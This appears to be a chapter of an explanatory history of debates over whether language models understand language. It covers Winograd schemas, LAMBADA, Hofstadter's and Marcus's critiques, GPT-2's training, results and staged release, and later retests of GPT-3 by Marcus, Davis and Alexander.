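The models had been trained only to predict words, without any solved schemas as examples. Fourteen of them combined answered 63.7 per cent of 273 questions correctly, against 52.8 per cent for the best earlier system. Some of the gain came from training four of the models on web pages chosen because they shared words with the test questions (though not the answers). The other ten, trained on general text, together reached 61.5 per cent.

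Trinh and Le saw signs of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", which is generous, because a program that knew the answers to 27 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would have got the same score. Still, with 273 questions, 63.7 per cent is easy to tell apart from guessing, unlike 52.8 per cent. Statistics over text did help with questions chosen to be Google-proof.

Saba objected in a commentary written in reply that swapping small words such as "because" and "although" reverses the meaning of a sentence but would barely change the probabilities a language model gives it. He presented no measurements to support this. His main objection was based on a sentence about a schoolboy called Dave, who wants to be a guitarist "because he thinks it is a great sounding instrument". "It" refers to the guitar, which the sentence never mentions. Because there is no candidate to put in place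 of the pronoun, Saba called the required probabilities undefined and concluded that neither this method nor "any other data-driven method" could find the answer.

Saba was right about the method he was discussing, which needs a list of candidates, but his conclusion doesn't follow for every other data-driven method. A language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, whether or not the word has appeared in the text, and it could learn from other texts that guitarists play guitars. Saba's claim was method-bound but covered all data-driven methods, while his argument works only against those that need a list of candidates. The claim was also about a task, though he added that data-driven programs might be useful for processing language and could not truly understand it.

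### The missing last word

Another test came from research on language models. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) observed in *The LAMBADA dataset* that some programs already produced sensible language in short stretches. A chatbot trained on conversations had answered "i'm a lawyer" when asked what its job was, and "i'm a doctor" when asked what it did. Each answer is fine alone, but Paperno and colleagues called the behaviour "somewhat parrot-like" because the program lost track of the wider context.

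In LAMBADA, the program has to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, Julia reassures a man that he can take her picture and tells him to click the shutter on top. In the last sentence, he nods, throws away his cigarette and takes the ___. A reader of the whole passage can guess "camera", but the last sentence alone gives almost no clue.

To ensure this, the researchers first removed passages whose last word was even slightly predictable to a set of simple language models. They kept a remaining passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the full text and everyone shown only the last sentence failed to guess it. About one in 25 passages survived, leaving 10,022.

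| Method | Correct on LAMBADA | Correct on unfiltered passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count-based model, with or without a memory of recent words | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Simple recurrent neural network | 0% | 15.4% |
| LSTM, a network with a longer memory | 0% | 21.9% |
| Memory Network, which can look back at stored text | 0% | 8.5% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |

Picking any capitalised word at random (last row) beat every real model, because nearly half of the missing words are names. But the near-zero scores exaggerate how bad the models were, because the filter had removed the passages that similar models found easy. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that standard language models were bound to fail "by design".

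The LAMBADA paper said that existing models could not do the task, but it did not claim that no machine ever could. It suggested that minor changes to those models were unlikely to be enough to reach human level. It also described the test as a way to encourage models "capable of genuine understanding" of broad context, which invites the inference that a model with a high score would have some understanding.

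### Hofstadter's towels

Google started to move its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and some journalists were suggesting that human translators might soon only correct a machine's mistakes. Douglas Hofstadter, who had given up his claim about chess in 1996, returned to the subject of machines and language in January 2018 with *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (Hofstadter, 2018). He described testing the service himself, partly, he admitted, out of terror that the journalists might be right.

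Hofstadter gave the program a remark about a couple who have everything in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. In French, the word for "his" or "her" depends on the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that specified the owners' sexes and asked the program to translate it into English. The program assigned everything to the man, writing "his own car and his own car".

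When a friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem, Hofstadter disagreed. He argued that understanding requires ideas, and that the program related words only to other words, so "bigger databases—even much bigger ones—won't turn the trick". This claim is about a particular method, and it matters for GPT-2 because its makers were betting on more text and larger networks. Hofstadter said that machines could in principle think, be funny and translate superbly, and he dismissed the philosophical view that silicon is the wrong stuff for meaning as "facile nonsense". But he expected this only when machines are as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, a conditional claim of the same form as the one he had made about chess in 1979.

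Hofstadter separated fluency from understanding more clearly than most. He granted that a machine might produce a whole paragraph superbly, but warned that this is exactly when people are fooled. He called this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple tricks and convinced some users that it understood them. He said he would "bow out" if a translation program wrote an artistic novel in witty, rhymed, metrical English verse.

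Hofstadter's standard for translation was certainly high, though the towels example was not a subtle test. One Chinese passage took him hours to translate, and on the blog Language Log, *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) said he was criticising the program for not being as good as himself. Another reply, *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), accepted much of his criticism but said he went "badly wrong in a few places".

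Hofstadter's standard was also an old one. About six months earlier, the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche had pointed out in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) that the field had changed its measure of success. According to Darwiche, early researchers asked how far a translation fell short of 100 per cent accuracy, and might test a program by translating a sentence into Russian and back. Users of web translation effectively ask how far it is above zero, because any idea of what a page says is better than none. Darwiche called this change "moving the goalposts", and considered it positive as long as people noticed it. The new standard was easier for machines to meet, but Hofstadter was still using the one that Bar-Hillel had used in 1960.

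### Marcus's square peg

In the same month, Marcus published ten concerns about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Several are about language. Most of the headings contain the words "thus far", which makes them claims about the state of deep learning at the time.

Marcus argued that programs could answer a question when the answer stood in the text, but did badly when they had to infer something the text did not state. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown that even the first ability was fragile. When they added an irrelevant but similar-sounding sentence to each passage, the average accuracy of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Marcus also listed questions that people can answer without training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He thought such common sense lay essentially outside the scope of deep learning, and as far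 as he knew nobody had tried to use deep learning for it. Trinh and Le reported their attempt five months later.

Marcus attributed most of these problems to one cause, which was that neural networks worked well on inputs close to their training examples and poorly on inputs further away. In a 1997 experiment, he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied other even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 as the last digit. He believed that modern networks had the same limitation. Since the range of possible sentences and meanings has no limit, he called deep learning a "square peg slammed into a round hole" when applied to open-ended language.

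Marcus argued that deep learning needed other tools alongside it to reach human-level flexibility. He did not want researchers to abandon it, and he conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else. His claim is therefore method-bound and fairly modest. Its weak point is that "close to the training examples" has no fixed meaning. A network trained on a large part of the internet has far more sentences close to its examples than one trained on a few thousand examples, and Marcus did not estimate how much difference that would make.

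### Who expected fluent machines?

The table separates what each critic said about the three abilities.

| Critic | Fluent text | The task | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No claim | No program can translate as well as a person without an editor | Not discussed separately |
| Chomsky, 1957 | No claim | Statistical models cannot tell grammatical nonsense from ungrammatical | Statistics do not explain how people know grammar |
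| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Programs can already bluff in conversation | Schemas are far beyond existing programs | Passing would be behaviour that shows thinking in people |
| Paperno and colleagues, 2016 | Good in short stretches | Existing models cannot use the wider context | Better models might have it |
| Hofstadter, 2018 | Whole paragraphs can sound fine | More data will not produce really good translation | Absent now, possible in principle |
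| Marcus, 2018 | No claim | Deep learning alone is a poor fit for open-ended inference | Existing systems are superficial |
| Saba, 2018 | No claim | No data-driven program can work out every reference | Data-driven programs do not have it |

None of the critics in the first column denied that machines could write fluently, and in three of the entries they conceded that machines already did so to some extent. Writing several good paragraphs would therefore not be enough to prove any of these critics wrong.

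The economist Robin Hanson came closest to predicting a program like GPT-2. In a 2017 blog post, *Better Babblers*, he described writing as knowing which words go with which. Simple correlations, he wrote, tell you what word tends to follow the last one or two, and more data and better methods capture longer, more complicated patterns. He called talk that relies mostly on simple correlations "babbling". After eighteen years of marking essays, he thought the median student learned which words belong together but not the concepts behind them, and usually answered wrongly when an exam question required the concepts. He also heard babbling in polite conversation, inspirational talks and public intellectuals' discussions of quantum mechanics.

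Hanson expected machines to get slowly better at babbling and to imitate weak student essays, so that schools would have to work harder to stop students from using them. He gave no date. He agreed with the sceptics that expert knowledge has a deep structure which simple correlations miss, and he thought such correlations were far from enough for many tasks. Unlike the sceptics, he doubted that people use that structure most of the time. If he was right, a machine could sound like a person for quite a while without understanding much, partly because people often talk without using that structure either.

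He also predicted that the more styles of conversation simple machines could manage, the more people would avoid those styles. People might do this by making deeper sense, but perhaps only by being more ironic or harder for outsiders to follow.

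## What GPT-2 could and could not do

The research company OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, two years after Robin Hanson predicted that machines would slowly get better at babbling. GPT-2 was much better at it than earlier programs. It could also make rough attempts at answering questions, summarising articles and translating, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the web.

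### Predicting the next word

GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list of 50,257. Given some text, it assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. Suppose the text is "The cat chased the", and ignore the difference between tokens and words. The probabilities (invented here) might be:

| Next word | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| mouse | 0.50 |
| ball | 0.25 |
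| dog | 0.05 |
| all other words together | 0.20 |

If the real text continues with "ball", training adjusts the network's weights so that "ball" would get a probability slightly above 0.25 in the same place. Nobody has to label examples, because the next word in the text is the right answer.

GPT-2 writes by picking a word at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. If it picks "ball", it next predicts what follows "The cat chased the ball". Claude Shannon generated text from word pairs in much the same way in 1948, but his procedure used only the previous word to choose the next. GPT-2 can use up to the previous 1,024 tokens, or roughly 700 to 800 words.

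### How a transformer uses the earlier words

A long memory helps only if the program can find the relevant word in it. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, described how GPT-2 gets from a text to its predictions:

1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about its position.
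2. In a step called attention, each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. The network gives every token a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information to pass on). The better a token's query matches another token's key, the more of that token's value it takes in.
3. A smaller network processes each token's numbers separately.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the network converts the last token's numbers into probabilities for the next one.

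Gary Marcus's sentence about the teenager who "previously crossed the Atlantic" and then "set a record" shows why attention is useful. Suppose the query for "set" matches the keys for "teenager", "crossed" and "Atlantic" with scores of 3, 1 and 1. The network weights them in proportion to *e*³, *e* and *e*, or about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so "teenager" gets 79 per cent of the weight. The distance between the words adds no steps, whereas in earlier recurrent networks information about the teenager had to pass through every word in between.

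This partly answers Marcus's doubts about neural networks and sentence structure, though training still has to find the right connections.

### The training text and the four models

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained how OpenAI built GPT-2. They wanted text on as many subjects as possible, but large archives of the web contain a lot of gibberish. They therefore collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, using only links that other users had given a score of at least three. The collection, WebText, held about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it.

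OpenAI trained four models of the same design. The table gives each model's number of parameters (adjustable weights) and its score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

| Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA | Public release in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 12 | 46.0% | February |
| 355 million | 24 | 55.5% | May |
| 774 million | 36 | 60.1% | August |
| 1.5 billion | 48 | 63.2% | November |

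The results below are for the largest model. OpenAI described it as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with over ten times the parameters and data. Even this model had not learned everything it could from WebText, since its predictions on unseen pages were still improving with more training.

### Why a prompt can set a task

Web pages contain many examples of people doing tasks. Radford and colleagues found English pages in WebText that contained a French sentence, followed by "which translates as" and the English. A program can predict the English well only if it can translate a little. People online also often write "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) before summarising a long post, so predicting what follows amounts to summarising the post.

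A user can exploit this by writing a text whose natural continuation is the answer. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article. To get a translation, they wrote several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The weights stayed the same. They called this zero-shot, meaning that the program had not been trained on labelled examples of the task, although the translation prompts did contain a few examples.

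The GPT-2 paper, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", also gave a more formal argument. A system trained to translate learns the probability of an output given an input. If the text itself states the task, a language model learns the same probability as part of learning to predict the whole text. A perfect predictor of such text would therefore also predict the translations perfectly.

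This argument doesn't establish how close a real model will get, and Radford and colleagues presented it as speculation they wanted to test. It also supports only the conclusion that a model could imitate well what people write. If most web pages gave the same wrong answer to a question, a perfect predictor would usually give that answer too.

### Records and weak results

The table compares GPT-2's main results with those of the best previous or specialised systems that Radford and colleagues or OpenAI cited. For English-to-French translation, the comparison is instead with the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

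| Test | GPT-2 | Comparison system | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 35.8 | 46.5 | Unknown |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 42.2 | 21.8 | Not given |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
| LAMBADA | 63.2% | 59.2% | Over 95% |
| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | 63.7% | Over 92% |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 55 | Nearly 89 | 89 |
| French to English | 11.5 | 33.5 | Not given |
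| English to French | 5 | 41.8 | Not given |
| Summaries of news articles | 21.4 | 32.8 | Not given |
| Natural Questions, factual answers | 4.1% | 30–50% | Not given |

**Language modelling.** Perplexity measures how well a program predicts real text. If a program gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the program is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. The seven include LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test, in which the program picks a missing word from ten options. The exception was One Billion Word, probably because its makers had shuffled the sentences, which destroys the long-range context that GPT-2 was good at using.

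The LAMBADA record needed a little help. GPT-2 first scored 52.7 per cent, less than the earlier record, because it often chose a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. Radford and colleagues then blocked very common words, which raised the score to 63.2 per cent. (The earlier record-holder had help too, since it could choose only words from the passage.)

GPT-2 correctly identified what the pronoun referred to in 193 of 273 Winograd schema questions, 19 more than the combined models of Trinh and Le. This was a record, but a person who knew 41 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same on average.

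To check whether GPT-2's training data, WebText, contained the test answers, Radford and colleagues searched it for eight-word sequences from the tests. Only one Winograd schema appeared in a context that gave the answer away, and removing every overlapping LAMBADA passage lowered the score on that test by only 0.3 points. GPT-2 did memorise some famous texts, however. Given the start of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText, it could reproduce the speech.

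CoQA is a reading comprehension test in which a program answers a series of questions about a passage and is scored on how many words its answers share with people's. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 or so training examples those systems learned from. But it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

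**Translation.** GPT-2 translated English into French slightly worse than a method that replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent, as measured by BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. It did better from French into English. Even this surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. One French sentence was about a man whose free hernia operation would allow him to work again. GPT-2 translated part of it as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel".

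A summary's score measures how much wording it shares with one written by a person. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0) and much lower than the article's first three sentences (31.6). They also mixed up details, such as how many cars had crashed. Without "TL;DR:" in the prompt, GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did help it summarise, though still badly.

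When asked factual questions, GPT-2 named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* but answered that California was the largest US state by area. Its overall score was very low, though the questions were hard to answer from memory. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, got 14 out of 100. The probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its answers helped to indicate which were right. Of the 1 per cent of answers with the highest probabilities, 63 per cent were correct.

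Radford and colleagues described these results modestly. They wrote that language models "begin to learn" such tasks, called GPT-2's summaries rudimentary and judged its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. They were more interested in the trend that larger models did better on nearly every test.

### Unicorns, contradictions and loops

GPT-2's most famous text continues a two-sentence prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It reads like a news report, with an invented biologist called Jorge Pérez, quotations from him and a cautious ending about DNA tests. It also contradicts itself almost immediately, naming the animals after "their distinctive horn" and then giving them four horns in the next sentence.

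OpenAI chose this sample as the best of ten attempts, and printed the number of attempts beside each of its examples. A report on stolen nuclear material and a battle scene in the style of *The Lord of the Rings* were first attempts, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in WebText, but GPT-2 could do badly on technical ones. Anyone who judged it by the published samples would have overestimated its usual output, though OpenAI had given readers enough information to avoid this.

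OpenAI also listed typical failures, including repetition, sudden changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water. Even the published samples have obvious faults. In the battle scene, the dwarf Gimli is "in the thick of the battle" but has not taken part in it.

The quality of GPT-2's writing depended heavily on how the program chose words from its own probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the unicorn prompt to the 774-million-parameter model and tried two other methods. Searching for the most probable continuation made the model repeat the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from all the probabilities produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge".

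Loops form because each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) later found a strong link between these loops and repetition in the training text. The nonsense arises because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, and these probabilities add up. If the unsuitable tokens share 2 per cent of the probability at every step, the chance of avoiding them all in a passage of 200 tokens is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Once the model picks one, it has to continue a text that contains it.

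OpenAI had avoided most of this in the unicorn story by limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. So part of GPT-2's fluency came from a simple rule its programmers added after training.

### The staged release

OpenAI at first released only the smallest model because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

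Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research organisation citing safety as a reason to keep AI work secret. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. According to The Next Web, the researcher Matt Gardner objected that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researchers he knew of had. IEEE Spectrum quoted the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton calling the technology "unremarkable".

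Lipton had a point about the method, which OpenAI described as a larger version of an existing one. But GPT-2 did set records, and finding out what a known method can do at a larger scale is also a result. The early access for journalists suggests that OpenAI wanted publicity, but doesn't show that its safety concerns were insincere. OpenAI spent the next nine months studying the risks with outside partners.

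Those partners included Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, who tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early study that OpenAI reported in August, 72 per cent of one group found its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, so the study tested the program's best output.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) included a later study in which people did not select the outputs. Brundage, who had analysed AlphaGo's progress in 2016, was by then working at OpenAI. Each model continued the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean ship, and 200 people per model rated the stories' credibility out of 10. The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for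 the largest, but the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant.

Many readers could not follow a logical thread through the stories. One noticed that a story implied the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the author might not be human. Kreps and McCain had asked about credibility, not authorship, so this is weaker evidence of human-like writing than it sounds. Solaiman and colleagues also cite an experiment that asked participants to tell machine text from human text. Paid online workers could not, but students who had first worked through some examples did much better.

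OpenAI released the largest model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). It had by then seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it warned that it could not observe every threat. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because by August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI found little misuse of the smaller models, but it is impossible to tell from those nine months whether the original worry was justified, because only OpenAI's partners had access to the largest model.

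### Which earlier claims GPT-2 affected

GPT-2 could statistically generate text that stayed fluent over several paragraphs. This was a large advance on Shannon's random text of 1948, but it did not prove any of the critics quoted earlier wrong, because none of them had denied that a machine could write this way.

GPT-2 weakened one of Noam Chomsky's premises, that a statistical model must reject any sentence whose parts it has never seen. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 reused eight-word sequences from WebText less often than human-written web pages did, so it was composing new sentences and not just copying. This does not affect Chomsky's conclusion about how people know grammar.

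Hanson's forecast that machines would imitate weak student essays was a good one. One of OpenAI's samples answers a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. The answer sounds confident but wanders, and it credits Thomas Jefferson with a famous remark by John Adams.

The evidence on tasks is more mixed. Hector Levesque and his co-authors had thought it wildly implausible that statistics about two verbs could settle one of their schemas, and Marcus had put common sense largely outside the scope of deep learning. GPT-2's score of 70.7 per cent on these schemas counts against both views without refuting either, because it still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. GPT-2's translations were far worse than those of existing systems, so they gave no evidence against Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's view of machine translation.

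Douglas Hofstadter's claim that much bigger databases would not produce good translation also still stood. The hernia sentence is the sort of error he had complained about, fluent English with the meaning reversed. But GPT-2's scores had risen with the size of the model on many tests, and nobody knew at what size the gains would stop. That trend was stronger evidence than the scores themselves against the view that more of the same would not help.

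GPT-2 did not settle whether such a model understands what it writes, and if John Searle's argument is right, no score could. Levesque and his co-authors were willing to treat success on their schemas as evidence of something like thinking, but GPT-2 scored more than 20 points below people on that test. Its other results were mixed. Its confidence in its factual answers was some guide to which were reliable, but it could also give a unicorn four horns one sentence after giving it one.

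## How critics judged GPT-2 and how their tests fared later

People who read the same GPT-2 samples in February 2019 disagreed about the model. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, saw it as a step towards general intelligence, while others considered it a very good autocomplete.

In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, Alexander argued that GPT-2's stories read like dreams because the program works like a dreaming brain. He described a theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and builds a model of the world to improve those predictions. Learning the concept of a bird, for example, makes it easier to predict a chirping noise. On this theory, GPT-2 might be learning in roughly the right way but with far too little capacity. (Roughly) Daily quotes his conclusion that "a brain running at 5% capacity" was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

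Some of his readers replied that GPT-2 was closer to a giant table of which words follow which. Sarah Constantin focused instead on the people reading its output. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she went through the unicorn story line by line and found faults beyond the extra horns, such as the suggestion that unicorns arose when a human met a unicorn. Readers who skim miss such faults, so a text may seem fluent only because nobody has read it carefully.

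Both sides could explain everything GPT-2 had written so far. To settle anything between them, someone had to predict what such a program would get wrong, then check the prediction when a larger one was built.

### Marcus's prompts

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Gary Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on how much knowledge a mind has to start with. The philosopher John Locke thought that experience supplies nearly all of it, whereas Marcus, like Noam Chomsky, thinks that minds need a good deal of built-in structure. GPT-2 had almost no built-in structure, so it was a fair test of Locke's view.

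Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stay on topic. When a prompt said that somebody had grown up in Athens and broke off after the word "fluent", GPT-2 continued with "Greek", although nobody had given it a list of countries and languages. But it did much worse with smaller places, and its answers changed from one attempt to the next. When a prompt said that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, it gave his likely language as Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". It scored about 20.6 per cent on a small set of test questions that Marcus had presented a month earlier.

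The table shows nine prompts that GPT-2 failed and how an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3, continued them when Alexander retried them in *My Bet* in June 2022. Alexander assigned the marks.

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-2 | GPT-3 in 2022 | Mark for GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two trophies on a table, then another; the total is | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each; the total is | 24 | 4 | Right |
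| I left my keys in a pub and went home; they are now | On a genie in a tower in England | In my purse | Wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | 6–8 drops of beer | A third of a litre of water | Wrong |
| If you drink bottles of hydrochloric acid, you will probably | Get sick of it fast | Die | Right |
| If you drop an anvil on your foot, it will tend to | Cramp up | Bleed | Doubtful |
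| I grew up in Mykonos and speak fluent | Creole | Greek | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton and speak fluent | Spanish | Spanish | Doubtful |
| I grew up in Hamburg and speak fluent | English | German | Right |

GPT-2's answers led Marcus to reject a broader claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told The New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding. Marcus called this "fundamentally misguided". He argued that people understand surprising sentences all the time, and that guessing that a number comes next is different from working out how many trophies are on the table.

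His essay therefore contains two kinds of claim. Anyone can test whether a program counts trophies correctly, but no score could refute the claim that prediction is not understanding, because someone who believes it can attribute even a perfect score to better prediction.

Alexander answers the second claim in a later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that the brain also organises itself by predicting what comes next, and ends up with a model of the world. If he is right, we can't tell whether a program understands anything from the fact that it learned by prediction. That seems correct, though it is not evidence that GPT-2 understood anything.

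In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus proposed a hybrid approach built on explicit knowledge, reasoning and "cognitive models". His claim still applied only to a particular method, and it implied that more data and larger networks would not fix the failures he had found.

### What the retest showed

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Alexander counted between five and seven right answers out of nine, depending on how strict the grading is.

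The comparison is biased towards showing improvement, because GPT-2's answers varied at random and these were prompts it had already failed. Even an unchanged program would have got some of them right the second time. But if it did about as well as on Marcus's test questions, it would be expected to get only two of the nine right. It would get five or more by luck about once in 45 tries, so the improvement was very probably real.

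Alexander also defended some of the answers he hadn't marked as right. He argued that "Spanish" was a sensible guess for Trenton, because people from New Jersey rarely boast to each other about speaking fluent English. When he asked instead for the likely first language of someone who grew up there, GPT-3 answered "English". His point about Trenton is fair, but rewording a question until the answer improves gives the program extra chances.

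A more worrying possibility is that GPT-3's training data included the questions. Marcus's prompts had been public for two years, and OpenAI kept its training data secret. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) gives a suspicious example. A question about the effects of Donald Trump's tweets had once produced different nonsense each time, including a link between the prices of corn and krill. In a later test, GPT-3 gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation.

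That looks like a manual fix, but general training in giving careful answers could have the same effect. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that anyone had patched the originals, but OpenAI could still have trained the model on many questions of the same type.

### New prompts and the charge of moving the goalposts

By then Marcus had published a second set of tests with Ernest Davis, who helped to create the Winograd schema test. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) examined GPT-3 a few months after OpenAI first described it. In one prompt, somebody absent-mindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half.

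The 2022 version of GPT-3 answered that the drinker survived and that the table's legs should be removed. Alexander gave it 4½ out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He described a cycle in which somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that a new program fails at trivial tasks, a bigger program then does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. He said Marcus might still be right that the programs lacked some kind of intelligence, but complained that none of the examples had turned out to depend on it.

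In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, published the next day, Marcus conceded that the programs were now more likely to get any given example right. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because they still lacked a model of the world and anybody could still make them fail. Davis had just done so, using a prompt that asks GPT-3 to reason step by step. Asked when a dead cow would be alive again, GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that somebody must bury the cow and that a new one takes that long to be born.

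Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any answers that had got worse. Across the full set of questions behind the 2020 article, Davis found a much smaller improvement, and some answers were worse than before.

These are good objections to Alexander's score. The complaint that fixing single examples, such as the one about trophies, proves little about understanding is also true, but so does failing them. The failures on the 2020 prompts were especially weak evidence, because Marcus and Davis had chosen the prompts to be hard and dropped those that a related program answered sensibly. They had said so openly and warned researchers against using the prompts to measure progress.

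*How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* accuses Marcus, and nearly all of AI's critics, of simply shifting the definition of "intelligent". Marcus says his goalposts "have remained the same" since *Rebooting AI*, the book he and Davis wrote before they had heard of GPT-2. The record mostly supports him, since he was already complaining about common sense and inference in January 2018, and his trophy and grape juice examples illustrated that complaint.

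However, he never said how reliable a program would have to be to satisfy him. In the same reply he offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failure in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. A program that got 99 per cent of such questions right would still fail ten times in a thousand, so he could win the bet even against a very reliable program. Such failures matter to anyone who has to rely on the program, but they don't show that it has no model of the world, just as people's mistakes don't show that people have none.

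The psychologist Steven Pinker took a similar position in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*. He doubted that each scaled-up GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders. Even if it did, he wrote, this would not show that human language works in the same way or that general intelligence was near. Because he said this in advance, he could hardly be accused of inventing the objection after a later model succeeded.

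### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that no amount of text would be enough for a machine to learn meaning. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. In their view, understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it.

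Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate. They concluded that a system trained only to predict text "cannot in principle" learn meaning, because its training data contains only the forms.

They illustrated this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

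The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with something like "great job" without being caught, because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus fails because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller tried the same emergency on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, putting the question to a "survivalist", and printed the first five answers. One was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was to put the sticks over your head, after which your heart would stop and you would feel no fear. They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals". It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number.

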